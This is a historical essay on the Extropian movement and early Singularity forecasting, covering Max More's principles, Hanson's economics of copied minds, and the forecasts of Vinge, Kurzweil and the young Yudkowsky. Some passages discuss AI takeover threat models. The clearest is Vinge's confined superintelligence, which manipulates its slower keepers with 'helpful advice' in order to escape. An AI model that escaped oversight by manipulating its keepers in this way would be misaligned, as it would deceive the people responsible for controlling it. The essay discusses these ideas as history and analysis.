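|---|---|
| Nick Szabo, computer scientist | Four articles, including one on "smart contracts", agreements that software enforces |
| Robin Hanson, economist | Articles on betting markets and uploads; a regular on the list and at parties |
| Hal Finney, programmer | Two articles, including one on electronic cash; posts to the list |
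| Hans Moravec | Two articles and the keynote at Extro 1 |
| Eric Drexler | A talk at Extro 1, a printed debate and a set of forecasts |
| Vernor Vinge, novelist | Comments on a draft of Hanson's article on uploads |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Comments on a draft of the group's principles in 1998 |
| Romana Machado, software engineer | A shared Extropian house in Sunnyvale and a free encryption program |

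Commenting on a friend's draft doesn't make someone a member of a movement. Extropy Institute's *Support our future* also lists Marvin Minsky in connection with a later online summit, which shows little more than that he was willing to appear beside the Extropians. Machado is the least famous person in the table and probably the most typical. Her five-step plan for fighting entropy was to look after your mind, look after your body, save money, learn self-defence and sign a cryonics contract.

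### Five principles, then seven

More published the first Extropian Principles in the magazine's sixth issue and kept revising them. Version 2.5, from 1993, had five principles: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. *Principles Of Extropy*, an online outline of the versions, notes that their initials spell "BEST DO IT SO". More (1996) posted version 2.6, *The Extropian Principles*, to the mailing list for newer subscribers, with the same names and short definitions. Version 3.0 had seven principles and changed much more than the names.

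| | Version 2.6 (1996) | Version 3.0 (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| First principle | Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress |
| Lifespan sought | "Unlimited" | "Indefinite" |
| Attitude | Dynamic Optimism | Practical Optimism |
| Society | Spontaneous Order, above all through free markets | Open Society, with no fixed "economic structures" |
| Environment | Attacks activists who foresee catastrophe | Calls growth compatible with environmental quality |
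| Singularity | Some Extropians expect one | No mention |

Vinge used the term "Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human minds take over progress and human forecasts fail. More (1998) explained that the new version of *The Extropian Principles* deliberately left out particular technologies and conclusions. He also dropped a sentence about people evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy".

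More (1998) circulated a draft of *Extropian Principles 3.0* in September 1998 and told the list that he wanted a style that felt "more sober" without losing the original spirit. Some members disliked the result, and one complained that Perpetual Progress was the opposite of Boundless Expansion, the name it replaced. In October 2000 More replied that Boundless Expansion had sounded to many people like growth for its own sake, a plan to "pave over the universe", whereas Perpetual Progress stressed improvement. He had changed Dynamic Optimism to Practical Optimism because he wanted people to act instead of "hoping and wishing". He denied being politically correct and admitted that he missed the old acronym.

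His explanation of the first change is only partly convincing, because the principle's definition hardly changed. Perpetual Progress still meant "expanding into the universe and advancing without end", so it faced the same physical limits. The switch from an unlimited to an indefinite lifespan was more substantial, because only an unlimited lifespan depended on the fate of the universe.

### Can a duty to be optimistic spoil a forecast?

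In *Dynamický optimismus*, a Czech translation of an essay he first wrote in 1990, More (1998) defined optimism as a positive, empowering and rational attitude to what people can achieve, alone or together, and never meant it as a prediction that things would turn out well. He contrasted it with faith, which he described in the Principles as confidence that God, the state or even extraterrestrials will solve our problems. He argued that faith leads people to wait, while optimism leads them to work. The press didn't always notice the distinction. In December 1999 Robert Owen, a list member, quoted *Wired*'s description of the Extropians as "techno-believers with boundless faith", and said he found it unobjectionable.

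Optimism as a rule for action doesn't require believing that success is likely. Suppose a cryonics contract costs $100,000 and the buyer gives it a 2 per cent chance of working. The contract is worth the money if she values a second life at more than $5 million, even though she expects to stay dead. Many good research projects are also worth trying even though they will probably fail.

But More also wanted "positive expectations" to fuel action, which goes beyond a willingness to take long shots because an expectation is a forecast. He said that Extropians should acknowledge problems without letting them dominate their thinking, and that they would find it easier to stay optimistic among people who reinforced their optimism. Each piece of advice may be good for morale, but together they could easily lead someone to predict dates that are too early, because a person who dwells less on obstacles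 will overlook some of them, and friends with the same habit won't point them out.

Small errors of this kind compound quickly. If a technology needs five independent advances, and each has an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, the chance of getting all five by then is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Someone who puts each chance at 95 per cent instead gets 77 per cent, and expects the technology by 2030.

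The software engineer Dan Luu graded well-known forecasters in *futurist predictions* and rated Ray Kurzweil's predictions 7 per cent accurate. He blamed, among other habits, a similar optimistic "rounding up" of facts and a tendency to treat technologies as panaceas. Kurzweil didn't get these habits from More's principles, so his record can't show that the principles caused mistakes. Pessimists have made equally large errors. In 1969 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that pesticides would cut American life expectancy to 42 years by 1980.

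The Extropians had a remedy for unfounded optimism in Hanson's proposal for "idea futures", which appeared in the same issue of the magazine as "Dynamic Optimism". People would trade claims that paid out if a statement proved true. If a claim paid a dollar, a price of 30 cents would mean that traders together put the statement's chance at about 30 per cent. Traders who were more optimistic than the evidence justified would lose money to more careful ones. Version 3.0 also included a seventh principle, Rational Thinking, under which members should be ready to admit error and "place little weight on claims that cannot be checked". Whether members could follow both this principle and the one on optimism depended on how strictly they separated their plans from their predictions.

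### Too many people, too much time, too unnatural

People who heard that the Extropians wanted to abolish ageing tended to raise the same few objections. *Superlongevity Without Overpopulation*, which More first wrote in 1996 and later revised, lists them as overpopulation, the question of what anyone would do with so much time, and the claim that death is natural.

His first answer on overpopulation was moral. He argued that doctors don't refuse to treat a child with pneumonia because the child will add to the population, and that anyone who wanted to limit the population by limiting lifespans should consider executing everyone at seventy. He thought that if there were too many people, the decent solution was fewer births.

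His second answer, like Drexler's, was that longer lives multiply the population by a constant but don't change its rate of exponential growth. More compared a country where people live to 40 and couples have five children with one where people live to 90 and couples have four. If both countries begin with the same number of births a year, and parents are 25 on average when their children are born, the country with longer lives starts with more than one and a half times as many people. The other country overtakes it in about fifty years, and the gap then keeps growing.

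This is right for a life of 90 years, but if lives have no fixed end, the constant can grow too. If nobody died and each couple had 1.5 children, each generation would be three-quarters the size of the last, and the total would level off at four times the first generation. If each couple had two children, the total would never level off. At the present rate of roughly 130 million births a year, a world without deaths would add about four billion people every thirty years. So More's argument works only if people who live indefinitely always have fewer than two children per couple. He had some reason to expect this in rich countries, where populations were already set to shrink and where he thought the first treatments would be sold. He also cited a calculation by the demographer Jay Olshansky that immortality would make the American population grow more slowly than it had in the baby boom.

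On raw materials, More followed Simon, who argued that scarcity raises prices and that high prices make people find new supplies or substitutes. In 1980 Simon had bet Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper in ten years. Simon won on all five, including chromium, the example that *The Limits to Growth* had used. He was also lucky with the timing, since Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods.

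More's demographic figures tended to be optimistic. He accused demographers of having long overestimated growth, and reported that the world's population might peak at as few as eight billion and that the United Nations' middle projection peaked around 2040. The population passed eight billion in 2022, and the UN's 2024 projection puts the peak in the 2080s, at about 10.3 billion.

Boredom is a harder problem than it sounds, largely because of an argument by the English philosopher Bernard Williams. His essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play whom an elixir has kept at the age of 42 for three hundred years. Nothing interests her any longer, so she stops taking it and dies. Williams agreed that death is normally an evil, because people have what he called categorical desires. These are desires that give a person a reason to stay alive,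 such as the wish to finish a book or see a daughter grow up. Other desires, such as the wish for a comfortable chair, matter only if one is going to be alive anyway.

Williams then gave two conditions for an endless life to satisfy those desires. The person who lives on must really be her, and the life must make sense in terms of what she cares about now. If her character stays the same, everything that could happen to someone like her, and matter to her, will eventually have happened. If her character changes enough to keep life fresh, that life will no longer include what she cares about now, and she has little more reason to look forward to it than to a stranger's. On this argument, even a rich and varied world wouldn't help, because the limit is in the person.

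More replied in the magazine Cryonics (1991) that Williams's example was implausible, because the woman did the same things in the twentieth century as in the seventeenth. He blamed boredom on laziness. Art, games and friendships have no upper limit, he wrote, and people would give themselves new senses and better memories to enjoy them with. He argued that people could change enormously and still survive, since each stage of a person explains and causes the next. He expected to be very different in the year 5220 from how he was in 1991, but still to be Max More.

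That answers the worry that the changed person would be somebody else. It doesn't fully answer Williams, who could grant that the man of 5220 is More and still ask why the More of 1991 should want what that man wants. The best reply is that nobody has to care about the year 5220 all at once. A woman of thirty may have little in common with herself at eighty, yet at every age in between she can have good reasons to want the next ten years. This reply works for an indefinite lifespan, which a person can end when the reasons run out. Williams's argument is a stronger objection to the hope of literally endless experience, and to Moravec's picture of people who trade away their memories until none of their original aims remain.

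The third objection, that death is natural, is the weakest in its usual form, because smallpox was natural too. More wrote that "meekly accepting" natural limits was absurd, and any patient who takes antibiotics agrees with him up to a point. A better version of the objection is that death removes tyrants and makes room for people with new ideas. More believed that long lives would improve conduct by making people face the results of what they do. "It's not our children and grandchildren we're worried about," he told McClellan. "It's ourselves." People who lived for 300 years would then have a reason to protect the oceans, but a dictator who lived that long would still have no reason to give up power.

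### Why copied minds might be poor

Hanson (1994), himself an Extropian, made the most original challenge to the group's hopes. In *If Uploads Come First*, an article for *Extropy*, he asked what would happen to wages once people could copy minds, and concluded that abundance would not necessarily make the average mind comfortable.

Hanson had spent nine years in AI research and thought that designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks ever attempted. Copying a brain could be easier because engineers would not need to understand how it thinks, as Drexler had also argued. Hanson compared this to moving software to a new kind of computer. The first upload would then arrive in a world that still ran on human labour, and it would be a trained worker that anyone with a factory could duplicate.

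Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She is willing to be copied if the copy would find its life worth living, and she can borrow the money for the copy's hardware. Suppose a copy needs $3,000 a year for electricity and a bearable existence, and $2,000 to repay the loan. She will agree to a copy whenever a lawyer can earn more than $5,000. If lawyers earn $100,000 at first, she and her copies will keep making more copies until competition among them has driven the wage down to about $5,000. Even if most uploads refused to be copied, a few willing ones would be enough to cause this, and most contract lawyers could eventually be copies of her.

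Selection pushes wages lower still. The minds that multiply fastest are those that value life "even when life is hard", and lenders seek them out because they repay their debts. Values that took natural selection thousands of years to change could shift in a few rounds of copying. Hanson also expected uploads to lose their fear of death. A copy that ran out of money might mind losing its hardware about as much as a person minds forgetting a party after drinking too much.

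Total wealth would meanwhile soar. The standard economic model that Hanson used in a footnote makes output a product of powers of capital and labour. With typical values,

output = capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3).

If copying multiplies the labour force by a thousand while the stock of capital stays fixed, output and the income of capital owners both rise a hundredfold, but each worker's wage falls to a tenth. A person who had drawn just 1 per cent of her income from shares, and the rest from wages, would still come out about 10 per cent ahead. This is why Hanson, who thought almost everyone could gain, ended by advising people to save, diversify and buy mutual funds. If governments had to do something, he wanted them to tax uploads rather than ban them, arguing that delay would only make the change more sudden and increase the advantage of the first few people copied.

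People on the list were still arguing about this years later. In December 1999 Hanson explained the mechanism by comparing the growth rates of the economy and the population. For many thousands of years the economy had doubled about every 900 years, more slowly than people could breed, and incomes had stayed near subsistence. In the past few centuries it had doubled about every 15 years, faster than the population grew. The number of uploads could grow faster than the economy, even if the economy doubled every year. If the number of copies doubled every month, it would multiply by 4,096 in a year while the economy doubled, and average wealth would fall to about one two-thousandth of its earlier level.

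On 8 December 1999 another list member objected that one upload, or one AI, might do thousands of jobs at once with the help of simpler programs. The objection is serious because, although cheap labour would still drive down human wages, there might be no crowd of poor minds doing the work. On 15 July 2000 Finney told Hanson that he was still concerned about the uploads' quality of life. Hanson had likened an upload who chooses many poor copies over one rich one to a parent who chooses children over leisure. But the original makes that choice without facing any of the poverty, and the copies remember agreeing to it when they can no longer refuse.

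### Would the machines revolt?

The harm discussed in these exchanges could therefore come from machines that obeyed the law, paid their debts and worked for less than anyone else. The Extropians also discussed violence. In the same 1994 article, Hanson asked what would happen if uploads decided to seize everyone's property, and replied, "What if short people revolt tonight, and kill all the tall people?" He argued that short people could do this if they coordinated, but don't because many of their friends are tall and because a society that has killed its tall people might turn on its blond people next. Revolts, he added, are more common between groups that live apart. He concluded that people should let uploads live, work and trade among them, and that keeping uploads as property would be unwise. A footnote extends this conclusion to "A.I.s capable of wanting to revolt".

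For uploads the argument is fairly strong, since they begin as people with friends and habits. The footnote applies it to a much harder case. Short people also keep the peace because they need tall people and would lose heavily in a fight. A group of machines that could do every job better than people, and could copy itself at will, might not need anyone else or care who was next.

*Extropy* also printed a debate on "nanarchy", the idea that automated systems should police dangerous technology. Drexler, Hanson, Finney and Szabo took part. The idea is related to Drexler's active shields, and it was awkward for a magazine whose contributors distrusted any central power.

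In 1998 Hanson organised a discussion of Vinge's Singularity for the magazine's online successor. Max More doubted that machines would leap from human intelligence to something vastly greater. He also argued that even a superintelligence would have to work through an economy of slower people, companies and institutions, which would give everyone else time to adjust. This is reassuring only while the machine depends on those people and institutions. Drexler had already described how a state with assemblers and advanced AI could do without its people. By the same reasoning, an advanced AI with assemblers could do without them too.

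More has kept to this view. In his online newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, he published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June 2025 and "The Non-Singular Singularity" two months later. The Institute itself was cautious, but only in general terms. Version 3.0 favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", then added that Extropians would not "cringe before the unfamiliar". It named no technology to hold back and suggested no test for deciding when to stop. Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* later included a separate question on the dangers of biotechnology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence.

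### The forecasts of 1995

In its fifteenth issue, in 1995, *Extropy* asked seven people to predict when various developments would happen. They were Drexler, More, Szabo, FM-2030, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, the computer scientist Mark Miller, and Stephen Bridge, then president of Alcor. Their predictions included when people would have indefinite lifespans.

Drexler did worst of the seven, according to a commenter on *how and why to read drexler on ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter says Drexler expected that by 2026 there would be complete assemblers, uploaded minds, revived cryonics patients and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. None of this has happened. The commenter may be wrong about the last item, since a ship that left in 1995 would have had to average about a seventh of the speed of light just to reach the nearest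 star by 2026. Drexler may have meant a substantial part of the economy beyond the Earth, but apart from satellites, that hasn't happened either.

Another commenter pointed out that in 1986 Drexler had predicted a worldwide system of linked documents within a decade, and the World Wide Web arrived on schedule. The post's author suggested that if the 1995 predictions came true in the next thirty years, Drexler would have been wrong only by a factor of two, and that this would be mostly a success. The critic offered to eat a hat if more than one of them did. A factor-of-two error in timing matters much more to a man of forty wondering whether he will live to see a cure for ageing than to a historian of technology.

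FM-2030 had chosen his name partly because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. He died of cancer in 2000, and Alcor froze him. Finney died in 2014 and is also frozen there. More and thirteen colleagues wrote *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025), so thirty years after the magazine's survey, people in the field are still predicting dates for its progress. Uploading is also far off. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

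The magazine did better with ideas that needed only software. Finney's article on electronic cash and Szabo's on smart contracts described things that now exist, and in January 2009 Finney received the first bitcoin payment. Hanson's betting markets have become a large business. A few programmers could start building any of these without permission, and they didn't have to wait decades for a clinical trial or invent a new chemistry.

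Hanson described the mood of those years in an interview for Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *That was then, this is now, Robin Hanson edition* (2025). He said the Extropians thought they could see where the future was going and that "eventually we'd be right, but who knows exactly when". This belief is comfortable because no date can refute it, and it is very different from his own proposal that people bet on their forecasts.

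His article on uploads got the order of events wrong, because AI that can do skilled work arrived while uploading remained out of reach. He had allowed for this in a footnote, where he told readers to prepare for AI in exactly the same way, by owning something besides their ability to work. More's 1998 Principles also list artificial intelligence, tenth among fifteen technologies that would speed up the coming transformation, between "swift electronic communications" and neuroscience. Some younger members of the list already thought it should come first, since a superintelligence could invent the other fourteen.

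## 1993 to 2001: from expecting superintelligence to trying to build it

The most insistent of these younger members, Eliezer Yudkowsky, took the idea from Vernor Vinge, a novelist who was also a mathematician at San Diego State University. Vinge had offered the idea as a forecast, and it frightened him. By 2000 Yudkowsky had turned it into a plan with a deadline and, with the help of two friends, had founded an organisation to carry it out.

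### Vinge's forecast and his fears

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Charles Platt, who later profiled Moravec for *Wired*, had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. So Vinge gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

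Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. People might become so closely joined to their computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain itself. The first three depended largely on faster hardware, and Vinge cited Moravec for the hardware trend. He expected the event to surprise the people who caused it, and imagined them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters".

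Vinge quoted Good's condition that the machine be docile, but didn't believe anyone could meet it. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He said human extinction was possible but might not be the scariest result, since people do many things to animals besides killing them. He imagined minds as capable as ours working as components of larger minds, with some of these components only processing signals.

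Vinge also rejected Drexler's hope that people could confine such machines and use their results safely. He compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have ten years to plan for every five minutes of the masters' time, and would eventually give them "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. He also expected built-in rules to fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the dangerous machines.

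Like Drexler, Vinge thought competition would defeat any ban, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear" of it. He allowed that the Singularity might be impossible. In that case, he wrote, computers would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could manage the complexity of designing better ones.

Vinge had hoped that improving human intelligence would be safer than building a separate AI, but by the end of the paper he was no longer sure. Enhanced individuals might form a sinister elite, and people carry millions of years of evolved aggression, so a mind built from scratch could turn out kinder than an enhanced human one. Even the best outcome troubled him, because a mind that never grew would repeat itself after a few thousand years, and one that kept growing would eventually have little fellow feeling for the person it used to be. Despite his "rampant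 technological optimism", he wrote that he would have been more comfortable watching these events from a distance of a thousand years.

Vinge's range runs to the end of 2030, and few forecasts of AI from the early 1990s have held up as well. His description of a failed Singularity has not come true, since computers kept improving. But the only reason he gave for thinking people could influence the outcome was that they would set the initial conditions, and he admitted that he didn't know which conditions to set.

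### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil, who had invented a machine that reads print aloud to blind people, made the forecast more cheerful and much more detailed. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) is largely a history of AI, but its chronology continues into the future. Kurzweil expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one to pass Turing's test, by convincing people in conversation that it was human, between 2020 and 2070.

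*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) narrowed the dates. Kurzweil counted 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and supposed that every connection performs 200 calculations a second. This gives

100 billion × 1,000 × 200 = 20 million billion calculations a second,

which is 200 times Moravec's estimate of the year before. He still arrived at about the same date for a $1,000 computer with the power of a brain, because he expected faster growth.

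Kurzweil bases this on the argument, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, that any evolutionary process grows exponentially, and that technology is such a process because each generation of tools helps to make the next. He says the rate of growth also rises. By his figures, computing power doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two in the middle and every year by the end. Four times by 1999, one kind of hardware had reached its limits and another had replaced it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. That is decent evidence for a trend, but it doesn't establish a law. Bacteria in a flask also evolve, for example, and their numbers level off when the food runs out.

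| Forecast | Kurzweil's date | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the world chess champion | By 1998 | Correct: Deep Blue did so in 1997 |
| A $1,000 computer matches the brain | About 2020 | Late: a $2,000 graphics card does about a 200th of his figure in ordinary arithmetic, or a sixth in the coarsest arithmetic that neural networks can use |
| A computer passes Turing's test | 2020 to 2070, later 2029 | Passed in short conversations; his own stricter version has until the end of 2029 |
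| Machines say they are conscious, and most people believe them | 2029 | Some chatbots say so when prompted; few people are persuaded |
| Most thinking beings have no fixed lifespan | 2099 | Open |

Researchers in San Diego reported in 2025 that, after five-minute conversations, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a particular character. In Kurzweil's stricter version, each judge questions each candidate for two hours. Those terms come from a $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

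Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps his earlier dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. He also expects medicine to begin outpacing ageing for careful, well-off people in the early 2030s. For most of the years since 1999, 2029 looked much too early for human-level AI. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. The heads of several AI companies now give dates earlier than Kurzweil's. His forecasts about medicine have gone less well, and assessments of his overall record vary widely. He marked 86 per cent of his predictions for 2009 correct, whereas Dan Luu put his accuracy at 7 per cent. Many of the predictions were probably vague, since two honest graders would otherwise be unlikely to differ by that much.

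Kurzweil mostly did not share Vinge's dread. According to Reason (2007), Vinge thought that people would be like ants compared to a superintelligence and could not imagine what it would do, whereas in Kurzweil's version the AIs don't take over. Kurzweil expected people to merge with them. He gave the dangers a chapter in 2005, but he treated them as problems to manage on the way to a good outcome. Some listeners did not think the outcome he described was good. According to a report that the Foresight Institute passed on, after he spoke at a nanotechnology conference in 2000, a graduate student called his talk "the most hideous message that has been proposed in human history", and much of the audience giggled.

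Some readers of the 1999 book went on to build AI, including Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Yudkowsky's expectations didn't depend on the book, because he had published his own predicted date for superintelligence in 1996.

### What Yudkowsky read

In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), Yudkowsky named *A Step Farther Out*, by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, as a major influence on his childhood. He read it at nine, before he had heard any of the arguments about AI. Pournelle was answering Paul Ehrlich, the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*, and people who wanted to regulate nuclear power out of existence. Yudkowsky grew up thinking it was fairly clear which side was good and which was bad in such disputes.

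In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to the Extropians' list, Yudkowsky (1998) described discovering Vinge's idea of a singularity. He had grown up with a copy of Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* and shared the hopes of the people in it. He wanted to upload himself, walk through the worlds of his favourite novels, build a planet and explore the galaxy. Then he borrowed a collection of Vinge's stories from the library. On page 47 he read that human history would reach "a kind of singularity" beyond which nobody could extrapolate. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life".

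This is an unusually clear record of a book changing someone's plans, written within a few years of the event. It also shows how much of the book he did not adopt. The New Statesman describes him as ecstatic at this stage about the possibilities he saw in Vinge's work, though Vinge was uneasy about them.

In November 1996, a few months after the visit to the library, Yudkowsky published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" on the web. He was 17. In his announcement in *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) said that the essay would drive home how incomprehensible minds smarter than ours must be, and that it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity. He also said it contained the "Interim Meaning of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" These claims are hard to reconcile, because someone who knows nothing about life after the Singularity can't say that it is worth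 reaching. In 1998 Yudkowsky discussed the subject himself in *Singularity Analysis*, a series of "educated guesses" about life after the Singularity.

### Two years, one year, six months

The essay opens with a calculation. Computing speed doubles every two years, because engineers spend two years working on it. Once AIs as capable as those engineers take over, running on the computers they design, the doubling should take two years of *their* time. The first doubling therefore takes two years by the calendar. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months. The total is

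2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which, on paper, the speed is infinite. Yudkowsky combined this with the trend in hardware and an estimate of the brain's power, and got 2021. In the version that Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied onto her blog, the next line reads: "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

He was not the first to make this argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Chalmers also distinguishes this argument, in which machines only get faster, from Good's, in which each generation of machines is cleverer than the last. Vinge had already doubted that speed alone would achieve much, and asked whether a dog's mind would reach any human insight if it ran for a thousand years.

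The series also goes further than Kurzweil's law. In the equations in Kurzweil's appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), knowledge makes computers faster, faster computers add to knowledge, and spending on computing grows too. Growth keeps speeding up but remains finite at every date. In Yudkowsky's series, the AIs themselves speed up. Their speed, *S*, increases at a rate proportional to S², so it reaches infinity on a particular day.

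That conclusion depends on the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the one before. Suppose instead that each takes *g* times as much. The total time is then

4 ÷ (2 − g) years,

as long as *g* is less than 2.

| Extra work for each doubling | Time for the first four doublings, in years | Time for the whole series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 15 per cent | 2, 1.15, 0.66, 0.38 | 4.7 years |
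| 50 per cent | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 years |
| 100 per cent | 2, 2, 2, 2 | It never ends |

The history of chips supports Yudkowsky's argument here more than one might expect. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues reported that doubling the density of chips every two years took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Over some twenty-one doublings, that means each took about 15 per cent more work than the last, which would delay his result by only about eight months.

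A second assumption, that every step in making a faster computer speeds up along with the thinking, is a bigger problem. An advanced chip takes about three months to manufacture. If every doubling includes three months that faster thinking can't shorten, the series has no finite sum. A millionfold speed-up, or twenty doublings, would take about nine years instead of four. That would still be an extraordinary technological change, but people would have time to notice it happening. Chalmers adds that physics limits speed in any case, although human brains are probably nowhere near those limits.

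Readers disputed the starting point at once. On the Extropians' list, Eugene Leitl replied that computing power was not doubling every two years, and that "We're in the saturation zone already". He expected one more jump when computers with many processors became common, and then a wait for nanotechnology. He also complained that processors were hardly getting faster at fetching data from memory. Computing power went on growing for decades, so Yudkowsky was closer to right about the trend. Leitl was right that the growth would come from many processors working in parallel, and memory is still a bottleneck for AI chips.

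Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, later published an objection to all these arguments. From the 1980s on, computers became exponentially faster and chess programs exponentially more efficient, yet the programs' ratings rose in a straight line. On this view, exponential effort produces only steady improvement. But the result looks different if progress is measured by the odds of winning. A player rated 100 points above another should win 64 per cent of the time, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. On a graph of odds instead of ratings, the straight line becomes an exponential curve. Whether chess shows diminishing returns to intelligence therefore depends on which scale matters.

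Yudkowsky abandoned the calculation. The web page was labelled "obsolete", and he later wrote that the kind of Singularity he worked on had "little to do with Moore's Law", the trend in chips. In a later paper, he made the central issue the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by applying its intelligence to itself. This is the same quantity as *g*, and nobody has measured it for minds. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile account, notes that he soon changed the date from 2021 to 2025.

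### Three reasons to hurry

A forecast of 2021 doesn't tell anyone to do anything. Yudkowsky and those who agreed with him needed a reason to want the date sooner, and their writings contain three, which are easier to judge one step at a time. A later version of "Staring into the Singularity" protests at "a planetary death rate of 150,000 sentient beings per day". The reasoning runs:

1. About 150,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence could soon put an end to this.
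2. Work on AI now will make superintelligence arrive earlier.
3. An early superintelligence is as likely to turn out well as a late one.

Therefore each day of delay costs about 150,000 lives.

The hope in the first premise came from Drexler, but he expected cell repair machines to provide the cure, and he wanted work to start early so that progress would be slow. Blaming each day's deaths on delay was new. The arithmetic is sound if the third premise is true, but that premise usually went unstated. Deaths at this rate came to about 55 million a year, or 0.9 per cent of the people alive in 2000. A year's delay would therefore save more of those people than died during it if it cut the risk that the machine killed everyone by more than about one percentage point. Rushing made sense to anyone who thought the risk was zero, but someone who thought it was 10 per cent, and that a few years of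 research might halve it, had good reason to wait.

In 1996 Yudkowsky did think the risk was close to zero, because he was sure that "the Powers will be ethical". ("Powers" is Vinge's word for superhuman minds.) Set out in full, this belief also has three premises:

1. Some things are truly good, whether or not anyone has discovered them.
2. A much greater mind than ours will discover what they are.
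3. A mind that knows what is truly good will do it.

People therefore only need to build the greatest mind they can and let it decide. Yudkowsky's 2000 plan describes an AI that improves itself "to the level where it can decide what to do next".

This argument didn't come from Drexler or Moravec. Drexler had written that a machine could displace humanity without being better in any respect except winning, and Moravec thought machines would replace people however kind they were. The idea that knowledge makes people good goes back at least to Socrates. Philosophers still dispute the first premise. The second is reasonable if the first is true, since finding things out is what intelligence is for. The third is weak, because a clever fraudster may understand why fraud is wrong and still commit it. Yudkowsky came to agree. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he described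 an AI that learns to value smiling people and ends up filling the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. He wrote that "raw cognitive power" does not by itself prevent this.

By September 1998 Yudkowsky had noticed that people might not survive even if all three premises were true. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms", since efficiency might require it. He then decided that it made no difference. He reasoned that every earlier generation had died, that humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years, and that it might not be so horrible if people died giving birth to something greater. Moravec had offered almost exactly the same consolation. Yudkowsky wrote that his dedication would stay much the same whether the chances in question were 0 or 90 per cent.

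That is hard to reconcile with the argument from daily deaths, because someone who objects to 150,000 deaths a day can hardly be indifferent to a 90 per cent chance of six billion. By 1998 he believed in something closer to a duty to create the successor, and hoped that doing so would also save living people.

The remaining reason concerned rivals:

1. If a technology is possible, somebody will build it.
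2. Nanotechnology is possible, and a war fought with it could kill everyone.
3. A superintelligence could prevent such a war, and probably nothing else could.

Yudkowsky concluded that someone must therefore build a superintelligence before nanotechnology arrives. The first two premises are Drexler's, and the third turned them into an argument for building superintelligence quickly. Drexler had proposed defensive machines under democratic control as the answer to the danger, and he saw advanced AI partly as another threat, while Yudkowsky saw it as the solution.

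In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote, "To win, we need to create an AI." To avoid losing, he added, "we need to outrace nanotechnology". He set a target of 2010, preferably 2005, and stressed that these were deadlines, not forecasts. No molecular assemblers had appeared by 2010, and none have since, so the competing technology that justified the hurry never arrived. He could not have known that in 1999, but nobody knew how to build assemblers then, so a deadline based on them was a poor reason to take risks with AI.

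The claim that nobody can stop progress also fits poorly with the rest of the plan, in which Yudkowsky worried a good deal about people who might stop it. He wanted politicians not to interfere and "citadels of technophobia worrying about something else". He was ready to fight or evade attempts to regulate AI, and thought certain laws could force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If laws could do that much in one country, an agreement among several might have done more. The argument also applies equally to every group that could build the machine, and each group that accepts it gives the others more reason to think someone will build it anyway.

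### An institute to build it

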